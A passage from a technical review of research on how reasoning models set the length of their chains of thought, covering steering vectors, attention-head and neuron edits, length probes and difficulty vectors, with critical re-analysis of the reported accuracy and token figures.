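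Difficulty seems to play a small part. Both groups consist of primary-school problems, so the range is narrow, although the ones that drew 1,000 tokens may have been somewhat harder for the model. The activations also come from the reasoning itself, so after 1,000 tokens of checks and second attempts, they reflect that text as well as the problem. The procedure doesn't isolate the model's estimate of difficulty at the end of the prompt.

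This means the result is compatible with all three accounts of reasoning length. Under the difficulty-sets-length account, the model's difficulty estimate could act earlier and affect length by moving activations along this same direction. It would be useful to measure whether hard problems already lie further along the direction than easy ones when the prompt ends. The steering results also don't include a comparison with random vectors of equal size.

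### A vector from "1 + 1"

The smallest contrast of this kind uses a single question and comes from *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025). The paper introduced Steering Target Atoms, a method that uses a sparse autoencoder (a second network that breaks activations into many separate features) to keep only the features relevant to the behaviour in question. No public autoencoder existed for the reasoning models, so for reasoning length the team used a plain difference between two activation vectors.

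The two vectors came from a short and a long answer to the question "1 + 1 =". The short answer has three sentences. The long one includes hesitation, examples with apples and books, and discussion of binary and sets before reaching the same result. Adding the difference between the vectors to the 7B distilled R1 model lengthened or shortened its reasoning on GSM8K, depending on the sign.

The long and short answers are to the same problem, so the vector cannot reflect a difference in actual difficulty. It could still reflect a difference in *perceived* difficulty, because the long answer is written as if 1 + 1 might be harder than it looks.

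The test was small, with 20 problems, five runs each and a limit of 3,000 new tokens. At a strength of −2, which in this set-up pushes towards longer reasoning, the model repeated its solutions and ran past the limit, so some of the extra length at strong settings was repetition. Wang and colleagues write that the model maintained its accuracy but give no accuracy figures for this experiment, where each problem accounts for 5 percentage points of accuracy.

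### Removing overthinking

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Models via Manifold Steering*, targeted overthinking, by which they mean redundant deliberation and too many rounds of checking. They found that a single direction captures this tendency and that intervening along it reduces overthinking. According to *Don't Overthink It*, they also found that overthinking occupies a low-dimensional manifold, a region with far fewer dimensions than the full activation space, and projected the intervention onto it to avoid noise from the other dimensions.

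As a made-up example of this noise, suppose the true difference between two groups has length 1, and the estimate of each number in a 3,584-number residual stream is off by about 0.02. The errors then have a combined length of 0.02 × √3,584 ≈ 1.2, which is more than the difference itself. If the true difference lies within ten known dimensions, projecting the estimate onto them keeps the difference and cuts the error to 0.02 × √10 ≈ 0.06. Some of the accuracy lost under steering could come from this noise rather than from shorter reasoning.

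Steering with a cleaner vector can still overshoot. *Efficient Reasoning via Constrained Optimization in Latent Space* (2026) warns that pushing activations away from overthinking without a target risks making the model underthink. The plan in the dance-class example, which contains no arithmetic, looks a lot like underthinking.

### Compressing the chain without losing accuracy

Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram (2025), in *Activation Steering for Chain-of-Thought Compression*, reached a very different result on accuracy. For each of 50 questions they took a verbose chain from the model under test and a concise chain from GPT-4o, which they had told to use mostly mathematics and very little English. In one pair about adding three polynomials, the verbose chain has 603 tokens and the concise one 251. They fed each question and chain to the model, recorded the activation at the final token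 in one layer, and averaged the differences:

v = mean of (h_concise − h_verbose)

They then added γv at that layer for every token the model generated. To choose γ, they limited how far steering could change the model's next-token probabilities. Their measure was the KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. If steering changes the logits (the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities) by a vector Δz, then

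KL ≤ ¼ ‖Δz‖²

For a small push, Δz is approximately γWv, where W describes how the logits respond to small changes at that layer. Keeping the KL divergence below a budget ε then gives

γ_max ≈ 2√ε / ‖Wv‖

The paper adds a correction for curvature. Its budget is ε = 0.001, which makes 2√ε about 0.063, so the logits as a whole may move by only about that much at a typical token. A change this small can still greatly change a chain of thought, because the model chooses thousands of tokens in a row.

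The table gives token counts and accuracy before and after steering. It also gives the ratio of chain length on MATH500 to chain length on GSM8K, calculated from the token counts.

| Model | GSM8K tokens | MATH500 tokens | MATH500 ÷ GSM8K | GSM8K accuracy | MATH500 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-distilled Qwen 7B | 1,080 → 536 | 3,984 → 1,543 | 3.7 → 2.9 | 88.6% → 88.6% | 88.8% → 89.0% |
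| R1-distilled Llama 8B | 2,610 → 850 | 3,554 → 2,353 | 1.4 → 2.8 | 89.1% → 89.3% | 89.2% → 89.2% |
| QwQ-32B | 1,530 → 830 | 4,508 → 2,222 | 2.9 → 2.7 | 96.5% → 96.4% | 93.8% → 94.2% |

Chains became a third to two-thirds shorter with almost no change in accuracy, whereas every push towards shorter reasoning in *ThinkEdit* reduced accuracy. The most likely explanation is that the two teams built their vectors from different kinds of short chain. GPT-4o's concise chains are complete solutions with the commentary removed, while a *ThinkEdit* chain of under 100 tokens may leave out the solution altogether. The starting points also differ, since even after compression the 8B model averaged 850 tokens per GSM8K problem, far more than any chain in the *ThinkEdit* short group. Steering strength matters as well. Azizi and colleagues found that accuracy on MATH500 dropped sharply once they raised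 γ well beyond their chosen value. A later version of the work, *Activation Steering for Chain-of-Thought Compression* (Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues, 2026), optimises the vector on 100 pairs and reports chains up to 69.4% shorter across five benchmarks, again without losing accuracy.

The steered layers match the "middle layers" result only loosely. The team steered at layer 21 of 28 in the Qwen model, 21 of 32 in the Llama model and 57 of 64 in QwQ-32B. They call this a mid-layer range, although layer 57 is almost nine-tenths of the way through QwQ-32B.

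Their vectors seem to contain little about difficulty. In the 7B model, the vectors built from GSM8K questions and from the harder MATH500 questions had a cosine similarity of 0.92, and each worked nearly as well on the other's test set. Azizi and colleagues interpret this as evidence that different tasks largely share a verbosity direction. Both vectors could also be separating GPT-4o's writing from the model's own, because GPT-4o wrote every concise chain.

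The swapped vectors also give a rough estimate of the length–difficulty slope, since the same vector is applied to both easier and harder problems. Unsteered, the 7B model wrote 3.7 times as many tokens on MATH500 as on GSM8K. With the GSM8K vector, it wrote 1,631 tokens on MATH500 and 536 on GSM8K, a ratio of 3.0. With the MATH500 vector, it wrote 1,543 and 611, a ratio of 2.5. Steering cut about half the tokens on the easier set and about three-fifths on the harder one, but the model still reasoned at much greater length on the harder set. In the 8B model, steering with a separate vector for each set doubled the ratio, because most of the reduction was on GSM8K.

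The slope is a crude estimate because it comes from two test sets that differ in wording as well as difficulty. Even so, the results show that a large change in how much a model writes can leave most of the gap between easier and harder problems in place. This is consistent with all three accounts, because adding a fixed vector doesn't erase the difference between an easy problem and a hard one. *Steering Large Reasoning Models Towards Concise Reasoning via Flow Matching* replaces the fixed vector with a learned shift that depends on the input. That could shorten reasoning more on easy problems than on hard ones, but the slope would then partly reflect what the steering method had learned, and not only how the model responds to difficulty.

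## Editing the attention heads that favour short thinking

Steering along the length direction changes how much a model writes, but it doesn't identify which parts of the network normally move activations along that direction. In the second half of *ThinkEdit*, Sun and colleagues searched for attention heads whose output points towards short reasoning. They then changed those heads' weights so that the heads could no longer move activations along the length direction.

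### Scoring the heads

A head multiplies the information it has gathered, A, by an output matrix, W_o, to get the vector C that it adds to the residual stream:

C = A W_o

The team used the short group, the thinking blocks of fewer than 100 tokens. For each head they averaged C over the tokens of each block and then over the blocks, which gives C̄. A head's score is the component of C̄ that points towards short reasoning:

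score = C̄ · (−v̂)

Here v̂ is the attention length direction for the head's layer, scaled to unit norm. It points towards long reasoning, so −v̂ points towards short reasoning.

Suppose the stream has two numbers and v̂ = (0.6, 0.8). Three heads might then score as follows:

| Head | Average output on short chains | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | (−2, −1) | 1.2 + 0.8 = 2.0 |
| B | (1, −1) | −0.6 + 0.8 = 0.2 |
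| C | (1, 2) | −0.6 − 1.6 = −2.2 |

Head A pushes towards short reasoning, head B has almost no effect in either direction, and head C pushes towards long reasoning. Sun and colleagues ranked all the heads in a model this way and called the top 4% short-thinking heads. That is about 41 heads in the 8B model, which has 32 layers of 32 heads. High scores were rare and clustered in the middle layers, where steering a single layer also had the largest effect.

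The score uses only the short chains, which is a weakness. If head A also writes (−2, −1) on long chains, it still scores 2.0, even though it can't be what makes some chains shorter than others. Subtracting each head's average on long chains would fix this. The averages also come from text that is already terse, so a head that only helps the model continue in a terse style would score highly even if something else had started that style.

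### Removing the direction from a head

The team orthogonalised each selected head's output matrix, replacing it with

W_o (I − v̂v̂ᵀ)

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged, and v̂v̂ᵀ extracts the part of a vector that lies along v̂. In the toy example,

I − v̂v̂ᵀ = [0.64, −0.48; −0.48, 0.36]

Multiplying head A's average output by this matrix gives

(−2, −1) → (−1.28 + 0.48, 0.96 − 0.36) = (−0.8, 0.6)

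The new vector has no component along v̂, since −0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0. All of the head's output passes through W_o, so changing this matrix once has the same effect as correcting the output at every token.

A head's output varies from token to token, and so does the effect of the edit. The table compares the edit with steering that adds (0.6, 0.8) every time:

| Head A's output at one token | Output after the edit | Change from the edit | Change from steering |
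|---|---|---|---|
| (−2, −1), towards short | (−0.8, 0.6) | (1.2, 1.6) | (0.6, 0.8) |
| (0.8, −0.6), neither | (0.8, −0.6) | (0, 0) | (0.6, 0.8) |
| (1, 0.5), towards long | (0.4, −0.3) | (−0.6, −0.8) | (0.6, 0.8) |

Sun and colleagues call the edit input-dependent because it makes a large change where the head pushes strongly toward short thinking and none where the head's output is unrelated. Its advantage over steering depends on how much the head's output varies. If the push is nearly the same at every token, deleting it amounts to adding a small constant vector, as steering does.

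The edit removes *any* writing along v̂, including pushes towards long reasoning (last row of the table), because the minus signs cancel: (−v̂)(−v̂)ᵀ = v̂v̂ᵀ. A head that favours short reasoning on short chains may favour long reasoning elsewhere, and there the edit would shorten reasoning instead of lengthening it.

The edit changes about 0.2% of the model's parameters and leaves the other 96% of heads and all the feed-forward layers as they were.

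### Accuracy after the edit

The published paper reports average accuracy gains of 6.39 percentage points on the shortest responses and 3.34 points overall, as Sun and colleagues state in its abstract. They tested the same three distilled R1 models as in the steering experiments, with ten runs per test set and a limit of 16,384 thinking tokens. One of the test sets consists of 378 elementary mathematics questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark. The table gives accuracy before and after the 4% edit:

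| Test set | 14B | 8B | 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 90.8% → 93.8% | 82.3% → 89.4% | 79.2% → 84.6% |
| MMLU elementary | 95.1% → 96.6% | 96.0% → 96.2% | 68.5% → 90.7% |
| MATH Level 1 | 96.3% → 96.4% | 93.5% → 94.4% | 93.0% → 93.7% |
| MATH Level 5 | 90.3% → 91.0% | 85.5% → 86.5% | 75.5% → 75.1% |
| MATH-500 | 91.5% → 91.9% | 87.3% → 88.1% | 82.2% → 82.2% |

The simple average of these 15 changes is 2.9 points, slightly below the abstract's figure. Half of the total comes from one cell, the 1.5B model on MMLU. Without that cell, the average is 1.5 points, and without GSM8K as well, it is 0.5. The 1.5B model's drop on Level 5 is about half the spread between runs, so it may be noise. On a 32B model, the edit added about 2 points on both GSM8K and MMLU, but lowered Level 1 accuracy by 0.4 points and left the other two sets almost unchanged.

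The 6.39-point gain is the average change among the shortest 5% of responses. Two of the three models show how uneven it is:

| Shortest 5% of responses | 8B, tokens | 8B, accuracy | 1.5B, tokens | 1.5B, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 73 → 110 | 88.9% → 96.3% | 79 → 103 | 88.5% → 92.6% |
| MMLU elementary | 371 → 399 | 97.2% → 97.8% | 62 → 81 | 62.8% → 87.8% |
| MATH Level 1 | 80 → 176 | 97.1% → 99.1% | 89 → 173 | 97.6% → 95.7% |
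| MATH Level 5 | 618 → 806 | 78.6% → 95.8% | 805 → 853 | 91.5% → 95.2% |
| MATH-500 | 160 → 373 | 82.0% → 95.6% | 250 → 531 | 82.4% → 90.8% |

The shortest responses before and after the edit may be to different problems, so accuracy in this group could rise simply because the model now reasons at greater length on problems it still gets wrong. Total errors help to check this. On Level 5, the 8B model's errors per run fell from about 14 to 3 among its shortest 5% of responses and by 13 over the whole set, so the edit probably did correct some very short failures. On MATH-500, the 1.5B model made about two fewer errors per run in the shortest group, but its total didn't change. Either the mistakes moved into longer responses or new mistakes offset the gains.

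### Did average length really stay the same?

Sun and colleagues report that the shortest responses grew while overall length stayed largely stable, with a net change of −0.27%. The first half of that holds up well, since the shortest 5% grew for every model on every test set. The second half depends on how one averages:

| Average tokens | 14B | 8B | 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 355 → 538 | 597 → 928 | 768 → 1,127 |
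| MMLU elementary | 185 → 291 | 1,487 → 1,518 | 517 → 769 |
| MATH Level 1 | 1,601 → 1,670 | 1,647 → 1,724 | 2,081 → 1,946 |
| MATH Level 5 | 4,306 → 4,244 | 4,789 → 4,774 | 6,360 → 5,522 |
| MATH-500 | 3,097 → 3,080 | 3,508 → 3,510 | 4,260 → 3,821 |

The −0.27% compares the sum of all the averages before the edit with the sum after it, so the long MATH responses have the most weight. Averaging the 15 percentage changes instead gives an increase of 16%. All three models reasoned for about 50% longer on GSM8K, but the 1.5B model's reduction of 838 tokens on Level 5 offsets much of this increase in the total.

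The edit also lengthened GSM8K responses that weren't among the shortest. In the 8B model, the shortest fifth grew by 68 tokens on average, while responses overall grew by an average of 330. This may be because the edit moved some responses from the terse planning style to the conversational one, which takes several hundred more tokens. Sun and colleagues don't report how often this happened.

These figures also give a rough estimate of the length–difficulty slope. The 8B model wrote 8.0 times as many tokens on Level 5 problems as on GSM8K before the edit, and 5.1 times as many after it. The gap narrowed by a similar proportion in the other two models. Within MATH, where the format is the same throughout, the ratio of Level 5 to Level 1 tokens barely changed, from 2.9 to 2.8 in the 8B model and from 2.7 to 2.5 in the 14B model. The narrower gap between Level 5 and GSM8K is therefore weak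 evidence that the edited heads had been shortening the reasoning on problems the model represented as easy.

MMLU gives a better comparison because the models answered identical questions. The 8B and 14B models found them about equally easy, with original accuracies of 96.0% and 95.1%. The 14B model originally used only 185 tokens per question, and the edit increased this by 58%. The 8B model originally used 1,487 tokens, and the edit increased this by 2%. How briefly a model reasons before the edit therefore seems to predict the edit's effect better than how easy the questions are for it. This evidence is only suggestive, because the two models were built from different base models, Qwen and Llama.

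### Other explanations for the gains

To test whether longer output alone improves accuracy, Sun and colleagues appended "Wait" whenever the model stopped after fewer than 500 tokens. On GSM8K, this raised the 8B model's accuracy from 82.3% to 84.3%, while editing just 2% of the heads raised it to 89.0%. Among the shortest 5% of responses, those with "Wait" were longer than the edited model's (132 tokens against 93) but less accurate (88.2% against 97.1%). The number of tokens alone therefore doesn't account for the gain. The edit seems to change the kind of reasoning as well as its length, although appending "Wait" is a rather crude way to make a model continue.

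The 1.5B model's 22-point gain on MMLU has more to do with answer format than with mathematics. Sun and colleagues read its responses and found that the unedited model sometimes ignored the multiple-choice format and that the edited one followed it more reliably. The unedited model also solved 93.0% of Level 1 competition problems but only 68.5% of the elementary questions, which would be very strange if the cause were poor mathematics. Appending "Wait" also recovered 8 points. The gain is real, but it shouldn't count as evidence that the model had been thinking too little about the mathematics.

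The experiments don't include an edit to randomly chosen heads. Sun and colleagues compared three edit sizes with the "Wait" method and the original model, which leaves open how much of the effect depends on the ranking. The results for different sizes are some help:

| 8B model on GSM8K | Accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 82.3% | 597 |
| 2% of heads edited | 89.0% | 850 |
| 4% of heads edited | 89.4% | 928 |
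| 8% of heads edited | 90.2% | 972 |

Editing the first 2% of heads, about 20 of them, produced most of the improvement. This could be because the highest-scoring heads matter most, or because the effect saturates quickly whichever heads the team edits.

Editing random heads would be a fairly weak control, because a typical head writes little along v̂, so removing that part changes its output little. A stricter control would remove a different direction from the same heads, chosen to carry as much of their output as v̂ does. Another good test would be to edit the heads at the bottom of the ranking, like head C, which should make reasoning shorter if the scores measure what Sun and colleagues think they do.

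### From steering vectors to heads and neurons

The ThinkEdit search covered only attention heads, so it couldn't show whether the feed-forward layers matter more. *Steer2Edit* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) extended the search to feed-forward neurons, the units whose outputs add up to the feed-forward output. It had the opposite goal of shortening reasoning without losing accuracy.

The vector v comes from the shortest 5% and longest 5% of a model's reasoning chains on the GSM8K training set. It is short minus long, so it now points towards *short* reasoning. It is computed from what each block adds to the residual stream, whereas the earlier work used the stream itself.

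Each head or neuron has a matrix W that turns its input into its contribution to the stream. Steer2Edit adds a small correction to it:

ΔW = λ v̂ k̂ᵀ

The correction has three parts:

- The output direction v̂ ensures that the edit changes only what the component writes along the length axis.
- The input direction k̂ is Wᵀv scaled to length 1. It makes the edit strongest on inputs where the component already writes strongly along that axis.
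- The number λ sets the size and sign of the edit.

To choose λ, the team first gave each component an importance score g, the cosine between v and the component's output for its average input. They then calculated

λ = sign(g) × max(|g| − ρα, 0) / (ρ(1 − α))

With ρ = 0.7 and α = 0.1, a component is edited only if its score exceeds 0.07 in absolute value. A score of 0.05 gives λ = 0, a score of 0.3 gives 0.37, and a score of −0.3 gives −0.37. A positive λ strengthens a component that already pushes towards short reasoning, and a negative λ weakens one that pushes towards long reasoning. Both edits shift the component's average output towards short reasoning. Although the paper calls ρ a budget, a larger ρ makes each edit smaller.

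Sun and colleagues tested Steer2Edit with Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 and OpenMath-Nemotron-7B on GSM8K, MATH-500, GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and CodeMMLU (multiple-choice programming questions). At matched accuracy, reasoning was on average 12.2% shorter with Steer2Edit than with ordinary steering along the same vector.

Stronger settings reduced accuracy. On the Qwen model, the configuration that the team used for its more detailed comparisons averaged 3,467 tokens and 79.0% accuracy, while a variant with a different input direction averaged 5,351 tokens and 88.0%. Most of the accuracy gap came from GPQA, where the first configuration scored 44.4% and the variant scored 67.5%. The gap was smaller on Nemotron, where the first configuration averaged 4,445 tokens against the variant's 5,131 and its accuracy was only 0.9 points lower.

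The amount of reasoning changed much more than its distribution over problems. The Qwen model wrote 4.1 times as many tokens on MATH-500 as on GSM8K with the full method, and 4.0 times as many with the variant. As with the fixed vectors of Azizi and colleagues, most of the gap between easier and harder problems remained after a large cut in length.

Two of the failed variants show why changes in length need careful interpretation. When the team set α to 0, which removes the threshold and lets the edit reach nearly every component, the Qwen model averaged 22,476 tokens and 17.6% accuracy, even though every edit was designed to shorten its reasoning. When they scored components without correcting for the size of their outputs, the model averaged 21 tokens and got almost everything wrong. Both edits had broken the model, so neither result is evidence about a length mechanism.

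### Heads or neurons?

*ThinkEdit* concludes that a small set of attention heads mainly drives short reasoning, while *Steer2Edit* finds that the best edits for length involve many neurons and that heads play a minor role. For the Qwen model, edits to heads had so little effect in the first round of the search that Sun and colleagues dropped them. Edits for refusing harmful requests and for truthfulness showed the reverse pattern, with a few attention heads producing most of the effect, so the method can find heads when they matter.

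These findings can both be right, because the models and tasks differ. Stopping a distilled R1 model from writing an 80-token plan may require changes to only a few heads, whereas making a habitually long-winded model concise may require changes throughout the network. Neurons also have an advantage in a search of this kind because they far outnumber heads. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model has roughly 350,000 feed-forward neurons but little more than 1,000 heads, so tiny edits to many neurons can add up to a large effect.

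Still, the second paper casts doubt on the word "predominantly" in the first. Editing some heads changed reasoning length, which shows that their output affects it. But ThinkEdit didn't compare those heads with neurons, so the result can't show that the heads are the main source of short reasoning. If many heads and neurons contribute to length, a search limited to one type will find only contributors of that type.

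### What the heads respond to

Neither kind of edit reveals why a component pushes towards short reasoning. A short-thinking head might respond to an internal estimate that the problem is easy, as the difficulty-sets-length account would predict. It might instead respond to the wording of the prompt, or to the terse sentences the model has just written. Removing the head's output along v̂ would lengthen the reasoning in all of these cases, because the edit changes only the head's output.

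Editing a weight also affects every token, as steering throughout the reasoning does, so we can't tell whether longer reasoning comes from a changed plan or a lower chance of stopping.

To test whether short-thinking heads respond to difficulty, researchers could measure each head's push along v̂ at the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything, on problems with the same format but different difficulty. If these heads push harder on easy problems, researchers could then give a head the input it receives on a hard problem while the model works on an easy one, and see whether the reasoning gets longer. They could also select heads for their response to difficulty and then check whether those heads affect reasoning length.

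## Adding the difference between hard and easy questions

The directions in the last two sections came from finished chains of thought, so they may capture differences between the text of long and short reasoning as well as whatever makes a model reason for longer. Sheng and colleagues (NeurIPS 2025) instead contrasted activations for hard and easy questions, recorded at the opening think tag, before the model had written any reasoning. Their experiments are the main evidence for the account that difficulty sets reasoning length.

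### Predicting length from the question

Sheng and colleagues first gave models the problems in MATH and counted the reasoning tokens. At every layer they fitted a linear probe to 90% of the problems and tested it on the rest. They used Lasso regression, which chooses weights w and a constant b to minimise

Σ (y − w·h − b)² + α Σ |wⱼ|

Here y is the reasoning length and h is the residual stream at the opening think tag. The first sum runs over problems. The second runs over weights and penalizes large ones, and this form of penalty sets many of them to exactly zero. The team used α = 10.

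Predicted and actual lengths correlated above 0.8 in all five models (the Qwen-based distilled R1 models with 1.5, 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and QwQ-32B). Later layers gave better predictions than earlier ones. Sheng and colleagues highlight a correlation of 0.84, so the probe accounts for about 0.84² = 71% of the variation in length. They conclude that the models plan their reasoning length in advance.

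Part of that correlation must come from the difficulty levels. Suppose, for example, that the five levels average 1,500, 2,500, 3,500, 4,500 and 6,000 tokens, with a standard deviation of 1,500 tokens within each level. A probe that detected only a problem's level would then reach a correlation of 0.72. Correlations within each level would show how much information the activations contain beyond the difficulty level, but the paper doesn't report them.

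Some of a probe's accuracy in predicting length could also come from the wording of the question. Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026), in *How Much is Left?*, measured this for Llama-3.1-8B, an instruction-tuned model that writes no separate thinking block. On GSM8K, guessing the median length every time gave an average error of 58.7 tokens. A regression on the prompt's length and vocabulary cut the error to 50.5, and a linear probe on the activations cut it to 42.3, so the text alone gave half of the probe's improvement. The probe couldn't have done much better, because repeated answers to one prompt differed from their median by about 35 tokens. *On Reasoning Strength Planning* has no comparison with a text-only predictor.

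*How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) raises a similar concern. On a parity task, the length of the reasoning follows the length of the input, so a model that represents the input length can appear to have planned the length of its reasoning. On less regular tasks, such as commonsense questions, the paper found no precise overall plan in the activations at the start of the reasoning.

Predictions of length also improve as the model writes. Merzouk and colleagues tested a probe that made a new estimate at every token against a simple countdown from the estimate at the end of the prompt. The probe was more accurate by more than a token in 13 of 20 combinations of model and dataset. *Predicting LLM Output Length via Entropy-Guided Representations* (2026), which forecasts length to help servers schedule requests efficiently, also includes a module that updates its forecast during generation. *Robust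 Length Prediction* (2026) treats the possible lengths for a single prompt as a heavy-tailed distribution, in which a few attempts run far longer than the rest. This evidence fits a rough expectation of length better than a fixed plan. Merzouk and colleagues avoid calling their own results evidence of a "plan" because they haven't shown that the model uses the estimate.

### Four vectors that nearly coincide

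Sheng and colleagues next averaged the activations at the opening think tag for each MATH level and subtracted the Level 1 average from each of the others:

r₂ = m₂ − m₁, r₃ = m₃ − m₁, r₄ = m₄ − m₁, r₅ = m₅ − m₁

In the layer where the four vectors are most closely aligned, their cosine similarities are around 0.99. They stay above 0.9 in the other layers and approach 1 near the end of the network. The norms grow with difficulty, roughly in proportion to the extra reasoning tokens at each level. The paper calls these vectors "pre-allocated" because they exist before the model starts to write.

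Some of the agreement is automatic, because all four vectors are differences from the same Level 1 average. If the five averages were unrelated random points, the four differences would still have cosines of about 0.5 with each other. Anything unusual about the Level 1 questions, such as being very short, would also push all four vectors in the same direction.

The growing norms are good evidence that the five levels lie close to a straight line, in order. For example, if r₂ has norm 1, r₃ has norm 2 and their cosine is 0.99, the step from Level 2 to Level 3 has a cosine of 0.96 with the step from Level 1 to Level 2. The norms don't establish what changes along that line, because harder problems differ from easier ones in wording, topic and the length of reasoning they receive.

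### Steering with the averaged vector

For steering, the team averaged the four vectors into one:

r = (r₂ + r₃ + r₄ + r₅) / 4

They added λr to the residual stream at every layer and token position, using each layer's own r. They varied the strength λ from −0.2 to +0.2 in steps of 0.05. Each model made eight attempts per problem, with a limit of 16,384 new tokens.

Even λ = 0.2 produces a large total change, because the additions accumulate over the layers, as they did in the ThinkEdit experiment. In the 28-layer 7B model, by the same rough estimate, they total 0.2 × 28 = 5.6 times the average gap between Level 1 and the harder levels. The true total is probably lower, but it may still exceed any difference between real problems.

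On MATH500, AIME 2024 and OlympiadBench, subtracting r shortened the reasoning and adding r lengthened it. The final answer stayed about the same length, which suggests that r is not a direction for general wordiness, since adding such a direction should lengthen the answer too.

The team also tested the vector outside mathematics. The table gives average reasoning tokens on GPQA Diamond, a subset of the GPQA science questions, with accuracy in brackets:

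| Model | λ = −0.2 | λ = −0.1 | λ = 0 | λ = +0.1 | λ = +0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-distilled 7B | 1,022 (5.7%) | 5,251 (22.3%) | 6,998 (33.9%) | 7,876 (40.2%) | 8,380 (40.3%) |
| R1-distilled 14B | 886 (15.4%) | 3,910 (23.2%) | 6,366 (50.8%) | 5,927 (51.6%) | 5,137 (50.2%) |
| R1-distilled 32B | 266 (17.4%) | 1,613 (19.1%) | 5,881 (55.8%) | 6,810 (59.8%) | 7,274 (54.3%) |
| QwQ-32B | 6,490 (48.4%) | 7,368 (59.4%) | 8,088 (60.6%) | 8,763 (60.2%) | 9,863 (55.9%) |

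A vector built from mathematics problems also changes the length of reasoning about science, so r probably doesn't encode only mathematical topics. The same λ affects QwQ-32B much less than the distilled models.

The 14B model is an exception to the pattern, since adding r and subtracting it both shorten its reasoning. This also happened when it wrote programs for LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, where it averaged 7,299 tokens unsteered, 6,733 at λ = −0.2 and 6,494 at λ = +0.2. When it had to work out what a program does, on the same benchmark, its reasoning lengthened with λ as expected. The paper describes the overall pattern as general and doesn't discuss this exception.

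With negative steering, all three distilled models in the table scored below 25% on GPQA at both −0.1 and −0.2. GPQA questions have four options, so a model that had simply thought too little should still get about 25% by guessing. Many of these outputs probably contained no usable answer, which would mean that the steering damaged the models as well as shortening their reasoning.

### What the steered reasoning looks like

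One of the paper's examples is the sum 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … + 99 − 100. The unsteered 32B model began "Okay, so I have this problem", paired the terms, then tried several other methods and recapped them all, using 2,253 tokens. The steered model began "First, I observe", paired the terms, got −50 and stopped.

The ThinkEdit vector produced the same change from chatty to impersonal writing on the dance-class problem, although Sheng and colleagues built their vector without chains of thought. Their vector may have this effect because they recorded activations at the position where the model generates its first word. If models tend to open easy problems with "First" and hard ones with "Okay", then r will include the difference between those openings, and an impersonal opening may lead to a short chain regardless of the model's estimate of difficulty.

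A table in the paper's appendix gives some support to this. It lists how steering changed the scores of four words, and the paper presents it as evidence that r promotes reflection. At λ = +0.2, the score changed by only about 0.00000009 for "Wait" and 0.000008 for "Hmm". At λ = −0.2, the score for "Alright" fell by 0.20. The paper calls these changes in logits, but some are so small that they look more like changes in probability. If they are, subtracting r made "Alright", a typical conversational opening, about 20 percentage points less likely.

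The style change can't explain all of the shortening. In another example, QwQ-32B answered a question about Kant in the same conversational style with and without steering, but the steered answer was still much shorter because it went back and forth less.

### Did adding the vector improve accuracy?

*On Reasoning Strength Planning* reports small gains from positive steering on almost every mathematics test:

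| Model | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-distilled 1.5B | 82.77% → 83.00% | 28.33% → 29.58% | 44.41% → 44.67% |
| R1-distilled 7B | 92.17% → 92.65% | 50.42% → 55.00% | 58.13% → 58.80% |
| R1-distilled 14B | 93.67% → 94.05% | 61.25% → 67.08% | 62.19% → 63.02% |
| R1-distilled 32B | 94.05% → 94.67% | 63.75% → 67.50% | 63.46% → 64.11% |
| QwQ-32B | 95.90% → 96.03% | 65.42% → 66.67% | 31.25% → 31.25% |

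The largest gains are on AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems. With eight attempts at each problem, the 7B model went from 121 correct answers out of 240 to 132.

*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) ran nine models 20 times each with different random seeds and found standard deviations of 5 to 15 percentage points between runs, with AIME 2024 among the most variable benchmarks. The standard error of a gain between two eight-run averages is half the standard deviation of a single run (√2/√8 = 1/2), or 2.5 to 7.5 points. The 7B model's gain of 4.6 points is therefore 0.6 to 1.8 standard errors, which could easily be chance. Only the 14B model's gain of 5.8 points could pass the usual threshold of two standard errors, and only if its runs varied as little as the most consistent ones in that study.

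Together, the five models gave 40 more correct answers out of 1,200, a gain of 3.3 points, and no model got worse. This is better evidence, but the choice of λ weakens it. The team tried four positive strengths and reported moderate ones that helped, but didn't describe a separate set of problems for choosing them. If all four strengths had the same true effect and each score had a standard error of 2 points, chance alone would put the best of the four about 2 points above their average. The gains on MATH500 are also within noise. The 7B model's gain of 0.48 points is about 19 more correct answers out of 4,000.

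The results outside mathematics are more convincing. On GPQA Diamond, the 7B model scored 2 to 6 points higher at all four positive strengths than without steering. On the LiveCodeBench task of working out what a program does, the 32B model's score rose from 79.5% to 93.6% at λ = +0.15, while its reasoning grew from 1,202 to 2,917 tokens. So longer reasoning along this direction probably helps some models on some tasks.

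Adding r can also sharply reduce accuracy. On the same task, the 1.5B model's reasoning grew from 4,682 tokens to 10,482 at λ = +0.2, and its accuracy fell from 8.7% to 0.8%. Subtracting r raised its accuracy to 26.3%. Sheng and colleagues found that in its long responses, the model tended to stop following the instructions and sometimes reached the token limit.

### The route through the end-of-thinking token

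Sheng and colleagues then measured the logit of the end-of-thinking token to find out how r changes length. In the 1.5B and 7B models, subtracting r raised that logit and adding r lowered it. The logits of randomly selected tokens and of the token that ends the whole response changed much less.

A small change in the end-of-thinking token's logit can noticeably change the length of reasoning. *Fuel Gauge* (2026) treats this length as the waiting time until the first end-of-thinking token, much as the stop-or-continue account does. If each token has a 1 in 4,000 chance of ending the block, the average length is 4,000 tokens. Lowering the logit by 0.1 multiplies the odds of ending by e^−0.1 ≈ 0.905, which raises the average to about 4,420.

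The logit result is compatible with all three accounts, because under each of them steering has to act by changing this token's probability or the text before it.

The vector might act on the end-of-thinking token directly, rather than through a computation about length. The team steered every layer, including the last ones, where little or no processing remains. Any part of r that aligns with the token's output weights directly changes its logit. r would contain such a part if models are slightly more likely to close the thinking block immediately on easy questions, because they would do so right after the opening think tag. Adding r at every later token would then make the end-of-thinking token less likely throughout the reasoning. Steering only the early layers, or only the opening tag, would help to rule this out.

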